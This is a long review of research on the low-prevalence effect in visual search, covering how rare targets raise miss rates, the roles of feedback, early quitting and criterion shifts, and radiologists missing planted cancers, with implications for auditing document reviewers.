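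An earlier meta-analysis, Horowitz's *Prevalence in visual search* (2017), did find differences between types of image. Rarity shifted the criterion less in searches of simulated baggage and more in searches for shapes. It covered 37 effects from 13 publications, only seven of which are also in the newer analysis. Caruso and colleagues couldn't get the data for some of the others.

The two analyses also used different methods. Effects from the same publication often resemble each other, for example because the same laboratory used the same images, and counting them as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Caruso and colleagues adjusted for this, while Horowitz didn't describe any adjustment. The newer result, from Caruso and colleagues, is probably more reliable for baggage. Their result for shapes is inconclusive because they had too few studies for a valid test.

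Both meta-analyses found that low prevalence raised the criterion without consistently changing sensitivity, and that professional experience made no reliable difference. Horowitz didn't test feedback.

### Missing studies and missing prevalences

Publication bias could explain why small studies reported the biggest criterion shifts, but Caruso and colleagues think real differences between experiments are a more likely explanation. The pattern also needs to be interpreted cautiously because the standard error of g grows with g itself, so a study with a large effect automatically looks less precise. Unpublished studies would have to be very different from published ones to reverse the direction of the effect, but they could easily make it smaller.

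The researchers also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, because the publications didn't report enough data and their authors didn't supply it. Neither meta-analysis includes the 2005 tool experiment.

Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the newer analysis were between 2% and 5%, with few above 10% or below 1%. The gaps in prevalence ranged from 25 to 48 percentage points, so a comparison of 1% with 50% would have been just outside the range. These limits matter because the straight line that Caruso and colleagues fitted gives implausible predictions for rarer targets. At 0.054 per percentage point, a drop from 1% to 0.1% would change g by only about 0.05. The phone game and the two tool experiments suggest that the ratio between prevalences matters more than the difference, in which case that drop could matter about as much as one from 10%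 to 1%.

No experiment described here measured the effect of overall prevalence below 1%. In the 2005 experiment, the drop from 10% to 1% raised misses by 14 percentage points. If a further drop to 0.1% raised them by the same amount, people would miss about 44% of tools. Players of the phone game missed 73% of the items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, but the game used different objects and included many common targets alongside the rare ones. A team whose reviewers face one error in a thousand items can reasonably expect a higher miss rate than at one in a hundred, but these experiments don't provide a reliable estimate of the increase.

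## Experiments that separate the causes of the extra misses

Someone who misses a rare target may have pressed the wrong key out of habit, stopped searching before reaching the target, or looked at it and dismissed it. Researchers have found evidence of all three. Habitual key presses matter mostly in quick, easy searches. In harder searches, most of the extra misses seem to come from stopping early and from demanding more evidence before reporting a target, and the mix varies by task.

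### Hasty key presses

When 98 displays out of 100 have no target, people may fall into a rhythm of pressing "absent" and press it even as they notice a target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, tested this by letting people take back an answer. Twenty young adults looked for tools among toys, fruit, clothes and birds, in displays of 3 to 18 objects. Half of them could press the Esc key during the next trial to reverse their last answer. Nobody got feedback on whether an answer was right. The miss rates were:

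| Prevalence | People who couldn't correct | People who could correct: first answers | People who could correct: final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Corrections made with the Esc key cut the rise in misses between 50% and 2% prevalence from 19 percentage points to 6, and the remaining rise wasn't statistically significant. About 94% of the corrections fixed misses, so people had evidently noticed many of the targets just after answering. People without the Esc key seem to have noticed some too, because they answered 161 milliseconds more slowly just after missing a rare target than just before it.

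Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence doesn't affect the error rate when people can correct themselves, but their evidence that the effect disappears completely is weak. Only ten people could make corrections, and each of them saw 20 targets at 2% prevalence, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real rise in the error rate from 4% to 10%. If the conclusion is right, researchers might safely add extra targets, as Fleck and Mitroff suggested, which would make rare-target searches much easier to study. A team could also plant errors without biasing its miss rate, as long as reviewers could change their answers.

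In *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) offered the same kind of correction to people searching realistic images of luggage, but this time the low-prevalence effect persisted. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Peltier and Becker didn't reproduce the original result either.

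The difficulty of the search probably explains the disagreement. Being able to correct an answer only helps people who realise they have made a mistake. Fleck and Mitroff's displays showed separate objects on a white background, and people answered in under three seconds on average, so someone could easily spot a hammer just as they pressed the key. In an X-ray of a packed bag, a gun may lie under other objects or at an odd angle. Someone who never looked at it, or mistook it for something else, has no reason to correct their answer.

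Rich and colleagues (2008), in *Why do we miss rare targets?*, found the same division within one set of experiments. People missed targets more often when they were rare, both in an easy search, where the target stood out at a glance, and in a hard search for a T among Ls. Making people wait before they could answer removed the extra misses in the easy search but not in the hard one, where people seemed to end the search too early.

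Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, tested whether the extra misses come from a habit of pressing one key quickly and repeatedly. If they do, people should make the same kind of mistake when targets are so common that the usual answer is "present". At 98% prevalence, people made more false alarms, but they didn't press "present" any faster, and they took much longer to answer "absent". In a second experiment, prevalence gradually rose and fell, and people's criterion (c) followed it while their sensitivity (d') stayed about the same. A change in how much evidence people want before answering can explain this pattern, but a habit of fast key presses can't.

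### Targets nobody looked at

An eye tracker can distinguish a search error, where the person never looked at the target, from an identification error, where they looked but didn't recognise it. The experimenter marks a region around each object and records where the eyes stop before the person answers.

*Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Peltier and Becker, 2016) reports an experiment in which search errors made up 76% of the misses at 10% prevalence. If the miss rate were 40%, for example, people would have looked at about 70% of the targets and recognised about 86% of those.

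The 76% is a share of all misses, not of the extra misses that rarity causes. Suppose the miss rate doubles from 20% to 40% when targets become rare, and 76% of the misses are then search errors. Search errors now make up about 30 of the 40 percentage points. If they made up 10 of the original 20, they account for the whole increase. If they made up 18, they account for only about 12 points of it, and identification errors account for the other 8. To tell these cases apart, an experiment must measure the share of each error type at both prevalences.

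Peltier and Becker's other eye measurements suggest that rarity affected both steps. When targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects before answering "absent". They also spent less time on each non-target but more time on the target before recognising it. Peltier and Becker explain the change in viewing times with a drift diffusion model, in which evidence about an object builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries, "target" or "not a target". If rarity moves the starting point closer to "not a target", people dismiss objects faster and need longer to recognise a target.

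Eye tracking can't always show why someone missed a target. People can notice an object next to the point they are looking at, and their eyes can rest on a target while they are thinking about something else. The classification is therefore most reliable when the objects are far apart and hard to recognise from the corner of the eye.

Where people look also matters. *Object-Scene Relationships Vary the Magnitude of Target Prevalence Effects in Visual Search* found that rarity raised misses less when targets were in typical places, such as where an object normally belongs in a room. Eye tracking showed that people spent a disproportionate amount of time looking in those places. A rare error in an unusual part of a document may therefore be especially easy to miss, and an audit that plants every error in an obvious place may not reveal this.

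### Searches that people can't end early

Hout, Walenchok and colleagues (2015), in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect*, tested whether the effect persists when people can't stop searching early. They showed objects in rapid succession, so that the computer controlled how long the search lasted. People looked for two kinds of target, one common and one rare. They still missed more of the rare kind, which suggests that stopping early doesn't cause all of the extra misses. In searches with eye tracking, people sometimes failed to report a rare target after looking directly at it.

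Half of the trials had a target of some kind, so people had little reason to expect nothing or to press "absent" automatically. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015) also had people search for a common and a rare target together, and found that most misses of the rare one were identification errors. The 76% from Peltier and Becker's experiment therefore doesn't hold in general. Early stopping probably matters more when nearly every item is clean, while failure to recognize the target probably matters more when people often find targets but one kind is rare.

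In the activation-threshold study, people looked for a T or an L among similar shapes. In the moving version, shapes drifted across the screen for 24 minutes, with 24 visible at any time and each taking about six seconds to cross. People pressed a key only when they saw a target, so they could not answer "absent" too soon. In the still version, each display stayed up for six seconds whatever people pressed.

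Among the 193 people in the first experiment, those who saw targets at 10% prevalence found 43.5% of them, and those who saw them at 40% found 48.4%. Lower prevalence reduced the hit rate by about 4 percentage points in the still version and 6 in the moving one, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second experiment, everyone searched for both letters, with one present 40% of the time and the other 10%. They found the common letter 41.4% of the times it appeared and the rare one 36.8%.

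The researchers think that rarity raises the activation threshold, so people look only at the objects that most resemble the target. This would make them finish sooner in a still display and let more targets drift past unexamined in a moving one. The detected targets clustered in the upper middle of the moving display, which suggests that people kept their eyes there and waited for shapes to arrive.

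The experiments are stronger evidence against quitting thresholds than for activation thresholds. A stricter criterion for recognising the rare letter would also produce more misses in both versions. The researchers doubt that this explains the whole effect, because most misses in Peltier and Becker's eye-tracking experiment were search errors. But that experiment used still displays that people could stop searching whenever they liked. The new experiments didn't track eye movements, so the researchers couldn't check whether people had looked at the letters they missed, or whether they had sometimes "quit" by looking away from the screen. The effects were also too small to tell whether rarity hurt performance equally in the two versions.

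### Making people search longer

If people miss rare targets because they stop searching too soon, slowing them down should reduce misses. *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search*, a conference abstract, reports a test of this with simulated X-rays of bags containing 3 to 18 objects. People missed 18% of the guns and knives at 50% prevalence and 40% at 1%. Another group saw a "speeding ticket" warning when their "absent" answers became faster than a limit based on how long they usually took to find a target. The warnings slowed these answers by about 700 milliseconds, but people missed just as many targets.

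Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, suggest that people may have decided there was no target, stopped looking, and held back their answer to avoid a warning. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that people might have started searching later, or that keeping track of time distracted them. In an audit, requiring reviewers to keep each document open for five minutes could fail for the same reasons.

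*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which searching in pairs also didn't increase detection of rare targets. If two people each missed 40% of targets independently, both would miss only 16% of them. The pairs may have done no better because both partners expected to find nothing and overlooked the same difficult targets. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe tried showing half of the objects first and the rest a second later, but this didn't help either.

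Peltier and Becker hoped to reduce search errors by showing people which parts of a display they hadn't looked at yet. In their 2017 experiments, people looked for one character in crowded "Where's Waldo?" pictures or for a T among Ls. Targets appeared in 10% of trials. In some conditions, a grey layer covered each part until the person looked at it. In others, the layer covered each part after the person had looked at it, or lifted automatically from one part after another.

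| Search and display | Miss rate without help | Miss rate with help | Time before a correct "absent" answer, without and with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waldo, grey until looked at | 34.7% | 24.5% | 30.8 and 37.8 seconds |
| Waldo, grey after being looked at | 34.1% | 46.6% | 29.8 and 19.4 seconds |
| Waldo, grey lifts automatically | 29.0% | 40.9% | 28.1 and 28.0 seconds |
| T among Ls, grey until looked at | 65.3% | 63.1% | 5.5 and 6.9 seconds |
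| T among Ls, grey after being looked at | 65.3% | 67.8% | 5.5 and 6.4 seconds |

Only one of the five displays reduced misses, and two increased them. Greying out the parts that people had already seen may have discouraged a second look. With greying, people returned to 13% of the parts of the Waldo pictures instead of 30%. Each part contained many figures, so people could easily have looked at the right part without noticing Waldo.

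The T search avoided that problem because each part had only one letter. People could see which letters they hadn't checked, but they still missed about two thirds of the Ts. They may have stopped before checking every letter, or looked at the T without recognising it. These experiments had no high-prevalence condition, so they can show whether the displays help people find rare targets, but not whether the displays reduce the difference in miss rates between rare and common targets.

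A more promising idea is to make "absent" harder to answer. In *Effortful responses change quitting strategies in visual search*, Durgin, McDaniel and Moher (2026) had people look for a vertical line among tilted ones. One condition required three key presses to answer "absent" and one to answer "present", and the other reversed this. When "absent" took three presses, people missed fewer targets and spent longer on displays without one. The researchers think people put off quitting to avoid the effort, but people might also have become more willing to answer "present". The experiment also had no condition with one press for each answer. An equivalent for document review might be to require a short note before a reviewer can pass an item, but this experiment didn't test document review.

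### Finding a target without deciding if it is one

Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, asked people to pick the object most similar to the target on every trial, whether or not the target was there. Across three experiments with about 40 adults each, people given ordinary instructions showed strong low-prevalence effects. With the new instruction and the same displays, the researchers couldn't detect an effect.

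The instruction removes two decisions at once. People never have to report that a display has no target, so they have less reason to quit early. They also don't have to judge whether the best candidate is similar enough to count as a target. Taylor and colleagues' result therefore can't show which decision causes the extra misses in an ordinary search.

Gillies and Kosovicheva, in *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*, added back one of the decisions. People clicked on the most T-like shape in a display and then answered whether it was a true T. When true Ts were rare, people were less likely to say yes to one. In a similar task with road videos, people clicked on the most hazardous place and then said whether a driver would need to respond. They located the hazards about equally well at both prevalences, but were less likely to say that a response was necessary when hazards were rare.

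The people in the video experiment had already found the hazard when they rejected it, which is some of the clearest evidence for a stricter criterion. This also limits how much the instruction can help at work. A reviewer could mark the most doubtful claim in every report, but someone would still have to decide whether that claim is wrong. Having a second person check each marked claim against its source might help, but these experiments didn't test that.

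### When a reviewer's workload suddenly has more errors

If most misses are slips, planting extra errors will break the habit of answering "clean", and the miss rate will fall. The fall should be small for reviewers who can reopen an item and change their answer, because they could already catch many of their slips. People who spend several minutes on each document also have less chance to build a rhythm than people who answer every three seconds.

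Early quitting would have a larger effect on an audit. A reviewer who starts finding errors has a reason to read more of each document, and will then find real errors they would normally never have reached. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, searchers took longer to answer "absent" when researchers added known targets. The change may take time. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people did 50 practice trials at each prevalence so that their quitting threshold and criterion could settle. If document reviewers adapt at a similar rate, their first few dozen items after planting starts may reflect their ordinary work better than later ones.

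If reviewers normally demand too much evidence before flagging a passage, more frequent errors should make them flag doubtful passages that they used to let through. They will catch more real errors but also raise more false alarms, even if they read no more than before.

Some reviewers may flag an item without having found anything. *Prevalence-based decisions undermine visual search* (Schwark, Macdonald and colleagues, 2013) reports that people answered "present" more often in difficult searches when they had reason to think targets were common. A similar pattern appeared even in a search that never contained a target. Lucky guesses like these raise the hit rate without detection. A team can exclude them by asking reviewers to point to the error and counting a planted error as caught only if the location is right.

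The kinds of error planted also matter, because people can miss a rare target while regularly finding a common one. If a team plants only wrong figures, reviewers may get better at spotting those but still miss invented quotations. The audit would then underestimate the miss rate for figures in ordinary work and give no useful estimate for quotations.

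## How feedback changes or reverses the effect

The low-prevalence effect is strongest when people learn after each item whether they were right. Without this feedback it often shrinks or disappears, and in some tasks it reverses: people flag doubtful items more often as targets become rarer. A team that plants flaws therefore has to decide whether to tell reviewers which ones they missed.

### What people learn from feedback

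Suppose a reviewer with a d' of 2 keeps the cutoff at the midpoint, so that the miss rate and the false alarm rate are both 16%. In 1,000 items, this gives:

| Prevalence | Items flagged | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 79 | 79 |
| 10% | 227 | 16 | 143 |

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) propose an explanation for why feedback can change the direction of the effect. With feedback, the reviewer would notice that nine out of ten mistakes are now false alarms, and might start flagging less. Without it, the reviewer would know only that they are flagging less than half as many items as before, so they might conclude that they have become too strict and start flagging more.

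Schwark, Sandry and colleagues (2012), in *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search*, suggest that people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. At 10% prevalence, the reviewer above would have to raise c to about 0.72 to do this, making 39 of each. The miss rate would then be 39%, much higher than 16% but lower than the 54% that minimises total mistakes.

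### When blue dots become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that people can widen a category as its members become rare. In the first study, 21 people saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, that ranged from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. They got no feedback. Half of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout for one group, while for the other this share fell in steps from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, the second group was calling some dots blue that it had called not blue at the start, while the first group's answers had hardly changed.

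This shift, called prevalence-induced concept change, still occurred when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become less common, and when they asked people to judge each colour the same way throughout. Offering $10 to the five most consistent people didn't stop it either, although the estimated shift was about 30% smaller than in a group with no bonus or request for consistency. When blue dots instead increased from 6% to 50%, people called fewer of the in-between dots blue.

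The same thing happened with more complex judgements. As threatening faces became rare, people judged more of the neutral ones to be a threat. In another study, people decided whether to approve research proposals. As unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the borderline ones. That task is the closest to document review, but the proposals had no objectively correct answer, so the extra rejections weren't necessarily mistakes. A reviewer deciding whether a paragraph is misleading faces a similarly vague standard, unlike one comparing a figure with its source.

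Lyu and colleagues then tested the effect of feedback on a similar task. They counted the bluer half of the range as blue so they could tell people whether each answer was right. The 51 people in the analysis each did 600 trials with feedback and 600 without. In both conditions, the share of blue dots dropped unannounced from 50% to 10% after 200 trials. After the drop, people called fewer dots blue when they had feedback, as in the low-prevalence effect, and more dots blue when they didn't. Their sensitivity stayed about the same in both conditions, so the main change was in the criterion.

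A second experiment, in which 48 people sorted rounded shapes from bumpy ones, gave the same result with feedback. Without feedback, people became more lenient only if they did that condition first. Those who had just finished the feedback condition kept the strict criterion they had learned.

With feedback, people also rejected some dots and shapes that were clearly targets, which a stricter view of borderline cases can't easily explain. They answered slightly faster when targets were rare, so haste may have caused some of these misses.

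### Skin lesions, faces, road hazards and blood cells

Researchers have since compared feedback with no feedback in more realistic tasks:

- **Skin lesions:** Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, collected judgements from 803 users of a phone app, who labelled images as melanoma or harmless moles. Melanomas made up 50% or 20% of each block of 80 images.
- **Blood cells:** Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested 25 novices and 21 medical professionals. They looked for blast cells, which are often a sign of blood cancer, as prevalence dropped from 50% to 20%.
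- **Face matching:** Papesh, Heisick and Warner (2018), in *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. The targets were pairs that didn't match.
- **Fake IDs:** *You shall not pass* (Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues, 2020) used a similar task, with mismatches in 20%, 50% or 80% of pairs. Some people got feedback on every answer, some only on their mistakes, and some got none.
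- **Road hazards:** *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) compared how often people missed hazards when these were rare and when they were common.
- **Letters:** Cox had people search for a T among Ls at 80% and 20% prevalence. One group of 106 people got feedback and another group of 98 didn't.

When targets were rarer, people's judgements changed as follows:

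| Task | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Stricter | No reliable change |
| Blood cells | Stricter | No reliable change |
| Face matching | Stricter | Little or no change |
| Fake IDs | Clear criterion shift | Slight shift |
| Road hazards | More misses | More misses, but a smaller rise |
| Letters | More misses and shorter searches | More false alarms, with no reliable change in misses or search time |

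Feedback strengthened the low-prevalence effect in all six tasks, and Caruso and colleagues also found larger criterion shifts with feedback when they pooled studies. Without feedback, only the letter search showed a clear reversal, and only in false alarms. In the skin lesion study, the average criterion without feedback fell from 0.34 at high prevalence to 0.31 at low prevalence, which would lower the miss rate by only about 1 percentage point for someone with a d' of 2.

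Results for face matching without feedback are mixed. Papesh and colleagues concluded that prevalence mattered only when people got feedback, but Lyu and colleagues describe the same study as showing a small reversal. In *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching*, people of ordinary ability were unexpectedly more accurate at low prevalence.

A reversal may be more likely when the category has no clear standard, as with "blue" or "unethical", though Lyu and colleagues note that no study has tested this systematically. If this is right, reviewers who look for vague faults, such as a misleading tone, could become stricter as those faults become rare, while reviewers who check figures would not.

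### The effect without feedback

People can also show the ordinary low-prevalence effect without feedback, as those who couldn't correct their answers did in Fleck and Mitroff's tool search. Knowing that targets are rare may be enough. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the same kind of blood cell images, in which people got no feedback but were told the prevalence before each block. The participants still became stricter when blast cells were rare. The medical professionals in the 2025 study may have known from their jobs that blast cells are rare. Those who started without feedback had an average criterion of 0.37 at 50% prevalence, compared with 0.04 for novices.

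This doesn't fit easily with the coloured-dot experiment, where warning people that blue dots would become less common did not stop them from calling more dots blue. But the warning didn't include an exact prevalence, and people had no fixed standard for blue. Either difference might explain the discrepancy.

Document reviewers may still have a high miss rate even when they get no feedback. A reviewer who has checked hundreds of clean reports, or who has heard that the AI system is 99% accurate, may already expect to find no errors.

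### How long the influence of feedback lasts

Feedback can affect people's later decisions. Wolfe analysed 2,080 pairs of consecutive blocks in the skin lesion study. People were less willing to call a lesion a melanoma after a block with feedback and few melanomas, and more willing after a block with feedback and 50% melanomas. Blocks without feedback had no consistent effect on the next block.

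The influence didn't fade measurably within the next 80 images, and it remained when Wolfe looked only at pairs of blocks that started more than two hours apart, some of them days apart. People chose when to take part and how many blocks to do, so the timing wasn't random, but the pattern was similar in each person's first pair of blocks.

This influence was large in the blood cell study. At 50% prevalence without feedback, novices had an average criterion of 0.89 if they had already done the feedback condition, which ended with 240 images at 20% prevalence, and 0.04 if they hadn't. At a d' of about 0.7, roughly what novices achieved, these criteria imply miss rates of about 70% and 38%. Both groups saw the same kind of images at the same prevalence and differed only in their earlier experience.

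Papesh and colleagues had less success when they tried to undo a strict criterion by giving people a block with many mismatched faces halfway through a low-prevalence task. The block didn't help in two of three experiments. In the third, which used an 18-item block, people became slightly more lenient for a while but were strongly conservative again by the last quarter of the task. Wolfe's blocks were much longer, which may be why their effect lasted.

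### False reports of missed targets

If people become strict because most of their mistakes are false alarms, telling them that they miss more targets than they do should make them more lenient. Schwark and colleagues tested this in a letter search. Most of the feedback was accurate, but on 20% of the trials without a target, it misled people into thinking they had missed one. These people found more of the real targets than people given only accurate feedback, but also made more false alarms. Participants gained points for correct answers and lost them for mistakes, so the experiment couldn't show whether false feedback would work without these incentives.

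*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* tested false feedback without points. Sixty people with no medical training searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer. After each block except the last, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers but that they themselves were missing about 40%. A second group read that they were missing about 16.5%, and a third got no feedback.

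People who thought they were doing badly missed fewer cancers than those without feedback (a difference of 1.63 standard deviations) but made more false alarms (1.29 standard deviations). They also searched longer before deciding a mammogram was clear. Their d' didn't differ reliably from that of the other groups, so they seem to have become more willing to report a cancer without getting better at telling cancers from normal tissue. Telling people they were doing well made no detectable difference.

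The researchers then tried to prevent the extra false alarms by telling people they were making too many misses and too many false alarms. This made the results worse, because false alarms still rose and misses did not reliably fall. With only 20 people per group, the experiment could have failed to detect a modest fall in misses.

Honest information about the stakes worked better. In another experiment, people read either a neutral description of breast screening or one that stressed the harm of wrong diagnoses and said their search might help save lives. The second group missed fewer cancers, with no detectable rise in false alarms. Lyu and colleagues also point out that false feedback may lose its effect in the workplace, because people are unlikely to keep responding to information they know to be unreliable.

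### Revealing planted flaws or staying silent

Most people who review text probably get little feedback on what they miss. When reviewers flag a correct sentence, its author may object the same day, but they hear about a missed error only if someone else finds it and traces it back to them. Wolfe describes a similar imbalance in airport screening, where staff can open a suspicious bag on the spot but probably never learn about a weapon they missed.

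This imbalance could make reviewers demand more evidence before they flag an error. Wolfe cites an experiment by Han and Dobbins in which people demanded more evidence after being told that their misses were correct answers. A reviewer who passes a flawed report and gets no complaint may likewise assume that passing it was correct.

When an audit reveals each planted flaw, reviewers learn that errors are more common than they thought and that they have been missing some. Both should make them flag more. They may also raise more false alarms, because with feedback on planted flaws alone, they learn about their misses but never about correct passages they flagged. This feedback is as one-sided as the false reports about missed cancers, although it is accurate.

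Lyu and colleagues suggest adding known cases to experts' work and giving immediate feedback on them, but note that the effects of such partial feedback are unknown. The fake ID study is encouraging because feedback given only on mistakes clearly shifted the criterion. However, that feedback covered every mistake, whereas feedback in an audit covers only misses of planted flaws.

In a silent audit, where reviewers don't learn which flaws were planted or whether they caught them, the miss rate may stay closer to its usual level. The closest test is the part of the blood cell study in which novices went from 20% prevalence with feedback to 50% without it. Their criterion was 0.83 in the first 60 images and 0.91 in the last 60, so they hadn't become more lenient even though blast cells were more than twice as common. The medical professionals didn't adjust reliably either.

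Reviewers who aren't told how they did still get some feedback. A reviewer who looks up a figure and finds it wrong knows at once that flagging it was correct. After several such finds, the reviewer may expect more errors and read more carefully. The participants in the blood cell study, by contrast, couldn't check their answers. They also judged one cell at a time, so they had no search to end early.

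For vague faults, a silent audit could make the measured miss rate too high. When blue dots became more common, people without feedback narrowed their idea of blue. Reviewers who suddenly see many badly misleading paragraphs might likewise pass mildly misleading ones they would normally flag. No experiment described here tested this with documents.

A team that wants to both measure and train reviewers can wait until it has recorded all the answers before revealing the planted flaws. The next audit may give a different result even at the same seeding rate, because reviewers will have learned from the first.

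## Radiologists and airport screeners at work

Trained professionals also miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. The best evidence comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Radiologists at one hospital missed 30% of a set of cancers mixed into their daily work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where half of the cases had cancer. The test differed from daily work in more than prevalence, though, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

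### Radiology's first studies

Radiologists were asking about prevalence long before psychologists had people search for tools in bags. Caruso and colleagues trace the question to Kundel, whose work from 1982 onwards suggested that low prevalence could bias radiologists' decisions and make published figures for sensitivity and specificity hard to interpret. In medicine, sensitivity usually means the hit rate rather than d', and specificity is the share of healthy people the test clears. If prevalence changes these rates, figures from a study where half of the patients are ill may not hold in a clinic where hardly anyone is.

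Egglin and Feinstein (1996) called this kind of problem "context bias". They put the same X-ray images of lung arteries into two larger sets, one with many blood clots and one with few. Radiologists found more of the clots in the shared images when the rest of the set had many clots.

Gur and colleagues (2003) then varied prevalence in a reading laboratory and found no change in radiologists' accuracy. Their measure of accuracy can stay the same while radiologists miss more disease, so this finding does not necessarily contradict the earlier result.

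### How misses can rise while accuracy stays the same

Gur and colleagues measured accuracy as the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible cutoff. To draw the curve, researchers usually ask for a confidence rating as well as, or instead of, a yes or no. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that each step between two ratings then counts as a possible cutoff, so a five-point scale gives four points on the curve.

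The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen image with disease gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 1 for a reader who ranks every diseased image above every healthy one, and 0.5 for a reader who guesses. Because the area depends only on the order of the ratings, it stays the same if a radiologist who expects little disease lowers every rating by the same amount. But fewer images then look suspicious enough for the radiologist to call the patient back.

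A radiologist with a d' of 2 has an area of 0.92 under the usual bell-curve assumptions, whichever of these criteria the radiologist uses:

| Criterion (c) | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 7% | 31% | 0.92 |
| 0 | 16% | 16% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 7% | 0.92 |

The criterion a radiologist actually uses affects patients, and the area under the ROC curve does not measure it. Gur and colleagues reanalysed their data in 2008 and found that confidence ratings had changed with prevalence. Evans and colleagues consider this consistent with a criterion shift.

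A radiologist who stops searching before reaching a tumour will rate the image like a healthy one. This ranks a diseased image among healthy ones, which reduces the area under the ROC curve. The area didn't change in that laboratory, so early quitting probably didn't cause many extra misses there.

Reed, Ryan and colleagues changed what radiologists expected without changing the images. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, 22 experienced radiologists looked for lung nodules in 30 chest X-rays, 15 of them abnormal. The researchers told them that 9, 15 or 22 of the images were abnormal. According to *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), the stated number had little effect on the ROC results, but radiologists spent longer on each image and looked at more places in it when they expected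 more disease.

*Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* describes an experiment that used patients' clinical histories to shape radiologists' expectations, because radiologists in a clinic aren't told an exact prevalence before they start. All 33 radiologists read the same 47 chest X-rays, and they reported too many abnormalities when they expected more of them. Telling reviewers about planted flaws before an audit could have a similar effect, even if the audit contains very few.

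### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

Evans and colleagues chose 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without. Biopsies had confirmed the cancers, and the other women had shown no sign of the disease for at least two more years. The researchers gave each case a fictitious name and patient number, and over nine months added them all to the ordinary screening work of a large teaching hospital.

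Fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience took part. They knew about the study but not which cases were planted, and none reported recognising one. Each case went to one radiologist, who decided as usual whether the woman needed further tests. If the radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on a planted case, a message revealed that it was planted, so no real patient record was affected. Radiologists who passed a planted cancer as healthy got no message.

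Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

| | Clinic | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of cancer | About 1% | 50% |
| Readings of each case | 1 | 6 |
| Miss rate | 30% | 12% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 27% |

The rise in misses was statistically significant, but the fall in false alarms wasn't. The clinic miss rate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 44%, because it comes from only 50 readings of cancers, 15 of them misses.

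Each of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six readers in the laboratory, and seven were found by all six. Seven is about the number to expect if each reader had an independent 88% chance of finding any given cancer, because all six would then find 46% of the 15. The seven cancers are good evidence that the signs were visible, but they don't show why the first reader overlooked them.

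This is the closest existing comparison of one set of planted cases at two prevalences in professional work. Because the cases were identical, easier cancers in the laboratory can't explain the gap. A hospital that measured its miss rate only in the laboratory session would have concluded that its radiologists missed about one in eight cancers of this kind, when they missed three in ten in the clinic.

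However, the 30% applies only to the planted cancers, which the researchers chose to vary in difficulty. Some of the planted mammograms had originally been read as healthy by a radiologist, and the women's cancer was found only one or two years later.

Planting the cases raised prevalence in the clinic from about 0.3% to about 1%. These figures imply roughly 7,000 ordinary screens with about 20 real cancers, so the planted cancers outnumbered the real ones by more than two to one. Evans and colleagues think the increase was too small to matter, and the fact that each radiologist saw only three or four planted cancers in nine months supports this. But if the ratio between prevalences matters more than the difference, as it did in the tool searches, a threefold increase could have lowered the miss rate somewhat, in which case the rate at natural prevalence would be higher than 30%.

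What counts as a target in this work is also not obvious. Wolfe notes that cancer might be present in 0.5% of screening images, but findings suspicious enough to need more tests might be present in 5–10% of cases. A radiologist who looks for anything suspicious finds it fairly often, even though most of these findings are harmless.

### Other differences between clinic and laboratory

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two phases should ideally have differed only in prevalence, but they consider this impossible. If they had added enough cancers to the clinic's caseload to reach even 10% prevalence, the radiologists would have noticed at once. Running the low-prevalence phase in the laboratory would have taken too long, since at the pace of the laboratory session each radiologist would need about 150 hours to read a set of cases with 50 cancers at 1% prevalence.

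The radiologists in the laboratory knew that they were being tested and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that they should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, so low motivation is unlikely to explain the extra misses in the clinic. They add that the clinic had more misses but fewer false alarms, as in other low-prevalence searches.

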